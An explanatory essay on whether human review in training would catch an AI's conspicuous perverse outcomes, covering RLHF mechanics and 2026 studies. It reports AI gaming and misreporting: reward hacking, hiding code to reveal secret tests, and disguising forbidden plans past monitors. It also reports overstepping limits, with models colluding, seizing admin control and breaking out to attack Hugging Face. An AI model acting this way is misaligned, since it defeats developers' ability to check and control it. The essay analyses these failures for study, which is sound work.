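# Would human review during training catch an AI's conspicuous perverse outcomes?

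## What are the perverse outcomes, and how are results judged during AI training?

People who build an artificial intelligence (AI) system have to tell it what counts as success. Many warnings about AI describe systems that succeed by that measure but produce something their makers would never have accepted. An AI with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their faces, and one with the goal of ending cancer might kill everyone who could develop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed such cases in *Superintelligence* (2014) under the name perverse instantiation, which the EA Forum entry *Perverse instantiation* defines as satisfying an AI's goals in ways contrary to its programmers' intentions. Both outcomes are conspicuous, meaning that an ordinary person who saw them would recognise them as bad at once. Critics of the warnings, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, doubt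 that anyone would build and release such a system without noticing. Whether they are right depends on how developers judge results, which the original examples mostly leave out.

### The smiling faces

The smile example began as a proposal for making AI safe. Bill Hibbard, a visualisation researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, distrusted using laws to control intelligent machines, because laws are ambiguous and a sufficiently clever machine would find the loopholes. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) suggested giving machines something like an emotion instead. Engineers would train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire the recogniser into a more powerful machine as its source of reinforcement. This would strengthen behaviour that made people happy and weaken behaviour that made them unhappy.

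Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, attacked the idea on a mailing list in May 2003. His message survives as a quotation in Hibbard's reply, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003). Yudkowsky wrote that a euphoria drug would satisfy Hibbard's recogniser, and so would quintillions of microscopic mannequins. Three years later, in a draft book chapter, he changed the mannequins to tiny molecular smiley faces tiling the galaxy, the version that became well known.

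Hibbard gave two answers. In 2003 he argued that intelligence consists in predicting the long-term effects of behaviour, so an intelligent machine would come to connect happiness with family, food, freedom and meaningful work. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but that this had never led him to consider replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. In *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), he argued that Yudkowsky's scenario contradicts itself, because the machine is intelligent enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

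The charge is weaker than it looks, because Hibbard's design separates the powerful machine from the recogniser that supplies its reinforcement. The machine may distinguish the two kinds of face perfectly well while the recogniser gives them the same mark. Hibbard replied that engineers able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser better than any human. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* answers that accuracy on known cases does not guarantee accuracy on unknown ones. If the training examples are smiles, frowns, cats, boats and cars, a rule that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles fits the examples as well as a rule that does not, and which rule the machine ends up with depends on how it generalises. Engineers who thought of tiny faces could add some to the examples, but they could not add cases that nobody had thought of.

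Yudkowsky then supposed that Hibbard had a perfect recogniser, one that accepts every human expression Hibbard would call a smile and nothing else. A weak AI with this recogniser could produce smiles only by pleasing people, but a superintelligent one, Yudkowsky wrote, could wire a person's face into a permanent smile. The recogniser would be correct to accept it, since the face and the smile are both real, so the problem is the choice of smiles as the goal.

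In Bostrom's version, which has the same structure, the goal is "Make us smile" and the perverse instantiation is to paralyse the muscles of the human face into constant beaming smiles. The academic John Danaher pointed out in a commentary for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, that most people who hear this goal picture an AI telling jokes, because human habits of thought keep them from considering other methods.

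In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) eventually conceded a related error, accepting that an AI with his kind of reinforcement would modify human beings to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought the smiley-face argument was mistaken, but now called it moot. The outcome he accepted is closer to Bostrom's paralysed faces than to molecular smiley faces.

### The dead patients

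The example of a disease that ends because the patients die is harder to trace to one author, but Hibbard's 2001 article already contains the core idea. He warned that giving machines the single aim of maximising average human happiness might reinforce behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people, since their deaths would raise the average.

The cancer version appears in full in *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) by the blogger Scott Alexander, who loosely adapted his explanations from Bostrom's book. He imagines giving a superintelligent AI the goal of curing cancer and supposes that it weighs how much cancer remains, how quickly the result comes, and how likely success is. By those measures, launching the world's nuclear missiles beats medical research, because it would leave no cancer, while medicines work only some of the time, and it would be faster and more certain to work than developing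 drugs. According to a summary by Shortform, the version in the AI researcher Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) emphasizes speed, and an AI that aims to find a cure fast might run unethical and dangerous clinical trials.

In other examples, the deaths come later. *An example of deadly non-general AI*, a LessWrong post that credits the philosopher Toby Ord with part of the idea, describes a drug-designing system whose product passes its trials and kills or sterilises people only after several years. *Examples of Superintelligence Risk* describes a very similar drug, a cancer preventative with a delayed toxin. The delay greatly affects what someone judging the drug can see, because the outcome is conspicuous only in its final stage.

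Older stories follow the same pattern. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary that accompanied a reading group on Bostrom's book, mentions genies, King Midas, and *With Folded Hands*, a 1947 story about machines. Most newcomers ask why an intelligent system would not know what its makers meant. The summary answers that it would know, but that what they meant is not part of the goal they gave it. Alexander compares this to contraception. People understand that evolution gave them a sexual drive because it led to reproduction, but they still use condoms.

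### Why the extreme scores highest

Yudkowsky (2016) argues in *Edge instantiation* that luck has little to do with these examples. He uses the term for the tendency of the highest-scoring solution to be a strange extreme, and treats it as a special case of perverse instantiation. "Make us smile" covers many situations, most of them pleasant, so a machine that picked one at random might well pick an ordinary one. But a machine that searches for the highest score tends to find an extreme one.

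The reason is a point that Yudkowsky credits to Russell: maximising some aspects of a solution tends to push the aspects that nobody constrained to extreme values. The smiley faces show how. Let M be the amount of matter available and m the amount that each face uses. The number of faces is then

N = M / m

and the goal mentions only N. Halving m doubles N, so the best solution by this measure has m as small as physics permits. Nobody asked for tiny faces; nobody asked for large ones either, and size was therefore free to go wherever it helped the count. In the cancer example the free quantity is the number of living people. The count of cancer cases reaches zero when the population does, and a goal that mentions only cases contains nothing to set against that.

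Suppose that people care about n quantities but the score depends on only k of them. Any change that raises the score then counts as an improvement, even if the gain is tiny and the harm to the other n − k quantities is enormous. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that makes people as safe as possible and reduces their freedom to zero in the process. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), Russell argues that designers cannot fix this by putting everything people care about into the score, because they cannot include and correctly weight every goal, exception and caveat, or even know what the right ones are. In an essay of his own, he instead proposes a machine that remains uncertain about its true objective and therefore defers to people.

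Smaller fixes tend to replace one extreme outcome with another. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI assigned to fill a cauldron floods the building because its score rises with the amount of water. Its designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms, so it builds other machines to carry the water. When they instead score it 1 for at least four buckets and 0 for fewer, it builds machines to refill the cauldron repeatedly, because this raises the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

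One participant in the reading group objected that it is easy to tell a machine to make ten paperclips without killing anyone or disturbing the world. The commenter argued that a machine that could not understand the second half of that instruction could not understand "paperclips" either. This is a fair reply to the idea that machines take words too literally. It is weaker when the goal is a score, because the designers then have to turn "disturbing the world" into a number, and Yudkowsky knew of no formula that captured the intuitive meaning.

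His argument has limits, some of which he states. It assumes that intelligence does not bring humane goals with it, and that human values are too complicated to write down in full. He also says that the problem is much less severe for less advanced systems, which have fewer strange options to choose from. The argument also describes a machine that searches a wide range of plans for the one that maximises a fixed function. Developers do not write such a function into present-day AI systems, which acquire their behaviour through training.

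### How training uses a score

AI systems that converse, write software or do office tasks are mostly neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train the network to predict the next fragment of text across a vast collection of writing. This gives it broad knowledge but no particular tendency to do what a user asks. Further training follows, much of it reinforcement learning, which adjusts the parameters according to how the system's own results are scored.

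A single round runs as follows. The training program gives the system a task, such as a medical question or a fault in a piece of software. The system produces a result, and because it makes each choice partly at random, several attempts at one task come out differently. Each result then receives a reward, the number that training pushes the system to increase. Finally the program adjusts the parameters so that the high-scoring attempts become more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. In the simplest form of the method the adjustment is

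change in parameters = step size × (R − b) × ∇ log p(y | x)

where x is the task, y is the result, and p(y | x) is the probability that the system currently gives to that result. The last term is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the result more likely. R is the reward, and b is a baseline, often the average reward on that task. If four attempts receive 9, 5, 5 and 1, the average is 5. The adjustment makes the first attempt more probable and the last less probable, and leaves the middle two alone. The round then repeats with new tasks, a great many times. A result that the system never produces has no R, so a system too weak to paralyse a face never receives a penalty for doing so.

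The reward can come from an automated grader, a program or model that scores results without human review. The usual example is a software test, which code either passes or fails. No such test exists for a letter of condolence or medical advice, so developers turn to reviewers, the people who judge an AI system's results. Having reviewers score every attempt would be too slow, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a second model to predict their scores.

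Reviewers see two results for the same task and choose the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because people rank two answers more consistently than they mark one answer out of ten. They then train a reward model, usually another neural network, which assigns a number r to any result. The standard assumption is that the probability of a reviewer preferring result A to result B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

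If the two numbers are equal, the probability is 50%. If r(A) is higher by 1, it is about 73%, and if higher by 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the reviewers' actual choices as probable as possible. After that, r replaces R in the reinforcement loop and scores far more results than any person reads. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the original system, because the reward model is unreliable on results unlike those the reviewers compared.

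Hibbard's 2001 proposal had much the same two stages as RLHF. People teach one machine to recognise what they approve of, and its output reinforces another. His later revision, which he quotes in *Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006), is closer still, because the recogniser keeps learning from human agreement, much as developers collect fresh comparisons while a system changes. But Hibbard's recogniser was meant to observe people's faces and voices in the world. The reward model in RLHF receives only the task and the result, and outputs a number that predicts what a reviewer would choose on seeing them.

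### Where people judge

A person may look at what a system does during training and at other points during deployment, when the system is used in the world.

| Point of review | Who judges | What a bad verdict can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Reviewers, with reward models and automated graders standing in for them | The system's parameters, directly |
| Tests before release | The developer's staff and outside testers, some of whom try to provoke bad behaviour | The decision to release; further training |
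| Monitoring after release | Staff who examine samples of use, often after automated filters have picked them out | Restrictions, withdrawal, a corrected version |
| Users' ratings | Anyone who marks an answer up or down | Later training, if the developer uses the ratings |

In the first row, a verdict (the mark a reviewer gives a result) changes the system automatically. In the other rows, somebody has to act on it first. Users who give ratings also see their own conversation but seldom what followed from it.

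The dispute about conspicuous outcomes depends on how the adjustment formula represents the quality of a result. Quality enters the formula only through R, which is the reviewer's verdict or a prediction of it. The formula has no separate term for what happened to the patient. If a reviewer sees the paralysed patient in person, R is low and training makes that method less probable. If the reviewer has only a photograph of him beaming, R may be high, and the parameters then change just as they would if he were smiling at a joke.

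## Why would training catch a paralysed smile or a dead patient?

Several critics of the classic warnings have argued that developers would catch anything as obvious as a paralysed smile or a dead patient. Steven Pinker points to testing, the computer scientist Yann LeCun to developers' ability to correct an objective, and the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose to the control that training gives developers over a system's parameters.

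### Testing and correction

In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker describes an AI that floods a town while keeping the water level steady behind a dam, another that turns all reachable matter into paper clips, and a third that makes people happy with dopamine drips. He calls these scenarios self-refuting because engineers gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI would have to be foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and an AI clever enough to rewire brains would have to make elementary blunders about what people meant. He had already made this argument in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018).

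The half about the AI is weaker because, as Pinker's own essay argues, being smart is not the same as wanting something. A system could therefore know what its makers meant without having it as a goal. Pinker also argues that balancing conflicting goals is part of intelligence. That may be true of goals a system already has, but it doesn't explain how the system would acquire a missing one.

His case about the engineers is stronger. He expects them to develop AI incrementally, design it to satisfy several conditions at once, test it before use and keep adjusting it, as they do with other technology. Death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% from their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, and he credits governments and engineers who used accident statistics to change rules and designs. He also argues that no machine could become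 all-powerful overnight, because it has to learn about the world one domain at a time, at the speed events happen. If so, an AI that started by telling jokes would make clumsy attempts at paralysing faces before it succeeded, and developers would see them. The accident record is a mixed precedent, though, because the statistics that led to the improvements partly counted people who had already died.

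LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate. The article led to a public argument with Stuart Russell and the neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio, transcribed as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

Russell described a toy problem in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. However small the chance of being switched off, the robot's best solution includes pressing the button. LeCun replied that nobody competent would build such a robot. He said designers would put safeguard terms into the objective and keep a way to add more when unforeseen bad behaviour appeared. He compared Russell's robot to a car without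 brakes, which would certainly kill people but which no manufacturer would have a reason to build.

Later in the exchange, LeCun listed points he hoped both sides could accept. Nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to change an objective, and must do so whenever bad effects emerge. They should also be able to teach a machine the finer points through simple interaction, much as they educate children. This last point is close to RLHF, which was already two years old.

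His example of correction was Facebook itself, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later dropped time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell answered that this proved his own point, because the company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people for hours every day. People noticed the bad effects and changed the objective, as LeCun would expect, but they noticed only in deployment, after the system had already affected its users.

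LeCun also observed that developers train nearly all AI systems in advance, and that the systems then carry out their tasks without regard to the objective. This supports the objection more than he suggested. If a system does not look for new ways to raise its score once it is in use, it will paralyse a face only if training made that behaviour likely, which means the behaviour must have scored well while developers could still look at it. This argument is weaker for agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, because an agent can work out a new method while carrying out a task.

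### Control through training

Pope and Belrose went further in their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023), where they argued that raising a child or training a pet, which people do routinely, looks much harder than training a friendly AI. A parent can reward or scold a child, but can't directly alter the brain connections that led to a lie. Developers can do something close to this, because training calculates which way to move each parameter. Experiments on AI are also easier, because researchers can copy a system, restore it to an earlier state and change one thing at a time.

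*Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* disputes several of the essay's other claims, including one about an AI that behaves well while secretly planning murder. Pope and Belrose expect gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters, to remove the plan, because the parts of the network that support it could be used to improve performance instead. The critic replies that the adjustments depend only on the score, so an agent that wants something unrelated to human welfare, and understands that it needs a high score for now, will get one and keep its aim.

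The disagreement is therefore about whether a hidden aim lowers the system's performance. Training tends to remove an aim that uses capacity that would otherwise raise the score, but it doesn't push against one that has no effect on performance. This dispute matters for outcomes that a system holds back until later. It hardly matters for outcomes that the system produces in training, because if it paralyses a face, the reviewer sees the result and the adjustment acts on whatever caused it.

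Pope and Belrose also argue that human values cannot be very complex, because children learn them within a few years. They say existing language models are already good at judging the morality of complicated actions, including ones that only a superintelligence could carry out. Such models would help with outcomes that no person has time to inspect. A language model that reads "paralyse the patients' facial muscles" in a plan needs no special training to object. The critic accepts that these models can judge consequences described to them, but doubts that they could foresee the consequences of a plan devised by a far more capable system. The same doubt applies to the essay's suggestion that each generation of controllable AI can help control the next. Weak systems' ability to supervise each other is little evidence about whether they could supervise much stronger ones.

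### The objection in five premises

Put together, these arguments give a chain of five premises. The difficulties that critics raise each attack a particular link.

1. The outcome occurs in training. The system paralyses a face or kills a patient, or at least proposes to, while developers are still scoring its results. A drug whose toxin acts years later breaks the chain here, because its verdict comes before the harm.
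2. A person sees it. Reward models and automated graders score most results with nobody looking, and they may miss the outcome or even reward it.
3. The person recognises it as bad. This holds by definition for a conspicuous outcome, but it fails for work that reviewers cannot judge, such as a long program with a buried fault.
4. The low mark changes the system. The adjustment described earlier guarantees a change only if training continues after the verdict. A failure that nobody can undo may leave no later round, or no reviewers to hold one.
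5. The change extends to similar outcomes. Marking down one paralysed face must also discourage the drugs, implants and operations that nobody has seen the system try. If training rewards appearance, the system may learn to avoid only the versions that reviewers notice.

All five have to hold, but they need not hold every time, and this makes the objection sturdier than it first looks. Suppose that reviewers look at 1% of results, chosen at random, and that paralysed faces turn up in 500 results over the course of training. The probability that reviewers see at least one is

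1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

and once they have seen one they can search for the others. The calculation depends on the outcome being frequent and the sample being random. An outcome that occurs once has a 1% chance of being in the sample.

Training also pushes hardest against the most conspicuously bad outcomes. In the reward-model formula, a 73% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 1. If 99% of reviewers prefer a joke to the paralysis, the gap is ln(99/1), or about 4.6.

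The starting point of training helps too, because a network that has learned to predict human writing will probably tell a joke if asked to make people smile. Zador made a related point against Russell's coffee robot example. He said that if someone asks for two numbers that add up to 4, 642 and −638 are a correct answer but not a natural one. Yudkowsky's argument about extremes is weaker for a system that starts from ordinary behaviour and changes a little at a time, because strange solutions have to turn up by chance before a reward can strengthen them.

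### The boat that went in circles

AI systems sometimes find strange solutions, and people have caught some of these. In December 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described an agent they had trained to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. Human players understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and gives no direct reward for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was about 20% higher than that of human players.

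The boat circled instead of racing during training, and people who saw it recognised at once that this was wrong. But no one's low mark counted, because the reward was only the game's own score. Every circle raised that score, so training reinforced the circling. Clark and Amodei suggested that a very small amount of human evaluation might have prevented the behaviour, which is the objection's claim applied to a real agent.

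This case favours the objection about as much as a real case could. Each attempt was short, the whole result was visible on a screen, and a burning boat in a video game harms nobody. It supports the claim that people notice grotesque solutions when they look, and also shows that a score can keep rising while the behaviour behind it gets worse.

### Training away ten known failures

Evidence from 2026 bears on the later links, which are whether marking down a known failure changes a system and whether the change spreads to new cases. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models, including deception, giving in to a user's false belief, helping with disguised harmful requests, power seeking and reward hacking. The work also appeared on a blog of the AI developer Anthropic under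 a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

The researchers were themselves AI agents, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method and applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program then tested the model on three to five benchmarks, standard sets of test cases, and the agent used the score to choose its next method. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

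closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

The starting score on one benchmark for invented facts was 0.577, so a method that raised it to 0.80 would close about 53% of the gap to a perfect score of 1. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks by taking the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. Separate checks ruled out methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

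The methods worked on all ten failures. According to Anthropic, they closed 26% to 96% of the gap, and 85% on average for deception. They also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then had another AI system hold conversations meant to provoke the bad behaviour, and scored the worst moment of each from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the average score fell from 8.7 to 2.1. For deception it fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7.

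Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research also devised methods, with up to eight hours for each proposal. The agents overtook the best human proposal on all seven failures that people worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their proposals after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

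In another test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap using only about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released model. Developers who have identified a failure and can measure it may therefore be able to reduce it with relatively little effort, even in a large system.

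How far the change spread depended heavily on how the agents measured the failure. When one team optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there, but only 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where the model became worse than before. The researchers repeated the experiment with disguised harmful requests, scoring each of three teams on a different benchmark. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but the average change on the others was close to zero. Some methods scored well by making the model refuse almost everything.

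If reviewers mark down paralysed faces in one kind of case, the system may learn little about other kinds. They would need to mark down several versions of the failure before they could expect the lesson to carry over, and choosing good versions requires knowing fairly well what the failure is.

The study also takes the earlier steps for granted, because nobody had to discover an unknown failure. Chen and colleagues chose failures that the models already showed, and kept only benchmarks on which a model scored between 0.05 and 0.9 before training. People inspected about 25 examples and 25 responses from each candidate benchmark, then fixed rules and language models did the scoring. Chen and colleagues accept that a rare or new failure might have no benchmark, leaving their agents with nothing to optimise.

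*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, argues that AI-produced research on tasks without such clear measures could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers could then wrongly believe they had made the next system safe. Chen and colleagues cite this argument and restrict their own claims to measurable failures.

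Anthropic's announcement reports improvements without degraded capabilities, but the paper claims only that the methods largely preserved them. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but the test could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. The researchers did not test whether the improvements would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

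The agents also tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Most resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score, while a few disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the program that approved their code. A monitoring model caught them partly by reading their written reasoning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, but thinks the same approach may not work on future models.

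### Examples and forecasts

Defenders of the classic warnings can accept most of this evidence. They usually answer that the paralysed face stands for the whole class of perverse instantiations. Zador came close to conceding this when he suggested that "killer robots" might be a metaphor for the whole set of frightening scenarios. An example has to be grotesque for readers to see at a glance that something has gone wrong, and that also makes it easy to catch.

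Human review changes which kinds of bad behaviour survive training. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system could learn 100 kinds, of which 80 are conspicuous. Training on reviewers' verdicts removes 95% of the conspicuous kinds and 10% of the others, leaving 4 conspicuous and 18 inconspicuous kinds. The total falls from 100 to 22, but most of the remaining kinds are ones that no reviewer would spot at once. Some people who worry about AI expect this. One reader of the LeCun–Russell debate commented that it had moved them towards expecting subtle failures, since people would notice obvious ones. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who expects training on human feedback to go badly wrong in powerful systems, concedes that it deals with everyday misbehaviour.

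If the paralysed smile is only an illustration, its vividness is no evidence that subtler failures will be disastrous, and anyone who claims they will be has to argue for it separately. A chatbot that flatters its users is the same kind of failure as the paralysed smile, but it is much less frightening.

Another reply is that Pinker's engineers may release an unsafe system anyway. In the 2019 debate Richard Mallah, another participant, pointed to strong economic reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough, and Bengio worried that a single person might act foolishly or greedily. Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* argues that even if controlling AI were technically easy, competition and poor coordination would still be good reasons to fear an AI takeover. These replies don't dispute the five premises. A developer under pressure may see the bad result, understand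 it and release the system anyway, so sandbox tests or a staged release help only if somebody acts on the results.

The objection still refutes the most familiar version of the story, in which a designer writes down a goal, switches on the machine and never checks what it does. Scott Alexander's cancer-curing AI goes straight from its instructions to using nuclear missiles, without ever being penalised in a trial for killing a laboratory animal to remove a tumour. A system trained on medical work would have gone through many such trials, so anyone who expects it to end a disease by killing the patients has to explain how that tendency survived them.

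## How much of what happens in training does a person see?

People see very little of what happens in training. Tests and other models do most of the scoring in the reinforcement learning that now shapes AI agents, and people review samples. The objection's second premise, that a person sees the paralysed face, is therefore false for most individual results, though it can still be true of behaviour that turns up often.

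### Three scores for one result

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three scores for a single result. True quality is how well the result meets what developers want, such as a correct program. Establishing it usually takes several experts with no time limit, which costs too much to do at scale. The human score is the one an individual reviewer would give under time pressure. The training score, R in the adjustment formula, is a cheaper automatic substitute for the human score.

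For the paralysed patient who looks happy in a photograph, the training score may be high while the other two scores are very low.

Wen and colleagues compared training scores, human reviewers' verdicts and actual correctness on programming problems. Each problem had about 34 tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them. Reviewers in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers gave a program full marks in training if it passed the two simplest tests. This training score had a correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between two reviewers. Correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with those verdicts. The training score closely approximated a hurried reviewer's judgment, and training on it made wrong programs more convincing to reviewers.

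A system can also exploit a training score in ways that would fool no person. Wen and colleagues describe a summarising model whose reward was ROUGE, a measure of how many words a summary shares with a reference text. The model learned to write summaries that scored well but were barely readable. They put the boat that circled for points in the same group, and consider such failures less harmful than those that mislead people, because people who recognise a bad result can reject it. Conspicuous outcomes belong in this group by definition, so whether human review catches them depends largely on how often anyone looks.

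### Who gives the marks

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), by the LLM-Core team at the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes training in which every step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts. Each attempt contained between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need 5.5 to 7.5 hours to read one attempt and 70 to 95 working years to read a whole step. Much of that text is probably code and files that a reviewer could skim, but even two minutes per attempt would take more than 800 hours per step, and training consists of many steps.

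Automated graders score the model's attempts in place of human reviewers. Xiaomi's team spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger of its two models, and grading took 12.7% of that, or about $330,000. For some tasks, the grader first runs pass/fail tests. A model then compares attempts at the same task, so that better solutions earn more among those that pass. The team lists spending more on graders as one of three ways to improve training, and it also built what it calls a multi-layer defence against reward hacking.

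Graders that mark writing have similar weaknesses. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), researchers trained a model to write biographies, with a reward that combined three components, including detail and correctness. Without a monitor, the model's detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96 while its correctness score fell from 0.23 to 0.11. It had learned to fill the text with exact dates, award years and institution names, many of them false, because each one counted as another claim. A developer who watched only the combined score would still have seen an improvement. A reader would notice the padding at once, but would have to look up the dates to find that they were wrong.

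*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how several versions of ChatGPT came to habitually mention goblins and similar creatures. The survey comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which has long warned about AI. OpenAI had made a reward model to give its systems a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to score answers that mentioned such creatures above answers that did not, so the systems learned to mention them. OpenAI then used those answers to train further models, which picked up the same habit.

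The goblins in the answers were harmless, but they got through a process in which people could have noticed them. A single goblin in one answer is only a joke, so a reviewer has no reason to mark it down. The pattern becomes noticeable when someone compares thousands of answers. A single paralysed face, by contrast, would be enough to raise the alarm.

### Twenty-five sightings

The following example uses invented figures. Suppose that a system produces 10 million results in training and that people review 50,000 of them, or 0.5%, chosen at random. Once in every 2,000 results the system cheats blatantly, for instance by deleting a test that its code could not pass. The number of cheats is

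10,000,000 / 2,000 = 5,000

and the number that reviewers can expect to see is

5,000 × 0.005 = 25

The chance that reviewers see no instance of the cheat is about e^−25, or roughly one in 70 billion, so sparse review is enough to discover it.

The reviewers' 25 low marks are not enough to train the cheat away. The automated grader alone scores the other 4,975 cases, and if it treats a missing test as a pass, each of them earns a high reward. The reviewers' marks are useful mainly as information, which someone has to act on by repairing the grader and searching for the remaining cases. RLHF does better here, because the reviewers' verdicts train a reward model, which may also give low scores to unseen cases that resemble the 25.

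Rewarding a cheat also makes it easier to find. If training raises its frequency from one result in 2,000 to one in 20, the same amount of review over the next 10 million results would find about 2,500 cases. A cheat can stay hidden for long only if it remains rare, perhaps because the situation that allows it is rare.

The example assumes a random sample, which favors the reviewers. If they read only answers from ordinary conversations, and the cheat occurs only in long programming tasks, they will see none of the 5,000. They also need the full record of what the system did, because the finished program may look normal once the test is gone.

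### Cheating by recent models

Most of the evidence about real systems comes from programming, where a test gives the score and a record of the work survives. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that recent leading models were reward hacking. Rogero reproduces its comparison of five sets of instructions:

| What the instructions added | Share reward hacking |
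| --- | --- |
| Nothing (original wording) | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The differences between the rows may be partly chance, but the rate was at least 70% with every wording. If vague instructions had caused the cheating, clear ones should have stopped it, but the models mostly kept cheating.

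METR could calculate these percentages only because it could tell cheating from honest work, which supports the claim that people recognise such cheating when they look. If a model cheated in 80% of its attempts, an inspector who checked five at random would have about a 0.03% chance of seeing no cheating. However, the models had already been through their developers' training, so whatever review took place there had not removed the cheating.

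A year later, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

The test was meant to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust, but the gap between the lowest and highest estimates still shows how much an automatic score can depend on whether someone has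 examined the work.

METR describes the misbehaviour as fairly overt and finds this reassuring, arguing that if OpenAI and METR could catch this cheating, they would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post, though METR says it did not change its conclusions in response.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025) uses the company's own training tasks to study what happens to a model that learns to cheat in training. According to Rogero's summary, learning to reward hack drastically increased other bad behaviour, including deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. RLHF then removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

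An engineer who caught a model sabotaging safety research would immediately recognise it as bad. But the correction worked only in some settings, so a developer who checked the model only in conversation would have concluded that the problem was solved. This resembles the non-random sample in the worked example, except that here the model had also received feedback and had improved wherever the feedback applied.

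One remedy from the same study is to tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. Cheating then counts as following instructions, and the model is less likely to learn a general habit of breaking rules. Rogero notes that researchers do not understand well why this works and have found gaps in it. The remedy does not stop the cheating, but it lets developers see which graders a model can beat.

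OpenAI's experience in 2026 counts more strongly against the objection, because the conduct was serious and nobody noticed it for a long time. Rogero, citing a conference talk by two OpenAI employees, describes models in training that exploited an internal software management system for over two months. They first used it to pass messages to each other and later gained administrator control. OpenAI found out when the system crashed in early July. It removed the models' access, fixed the weaknesses and continued training. Days later the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

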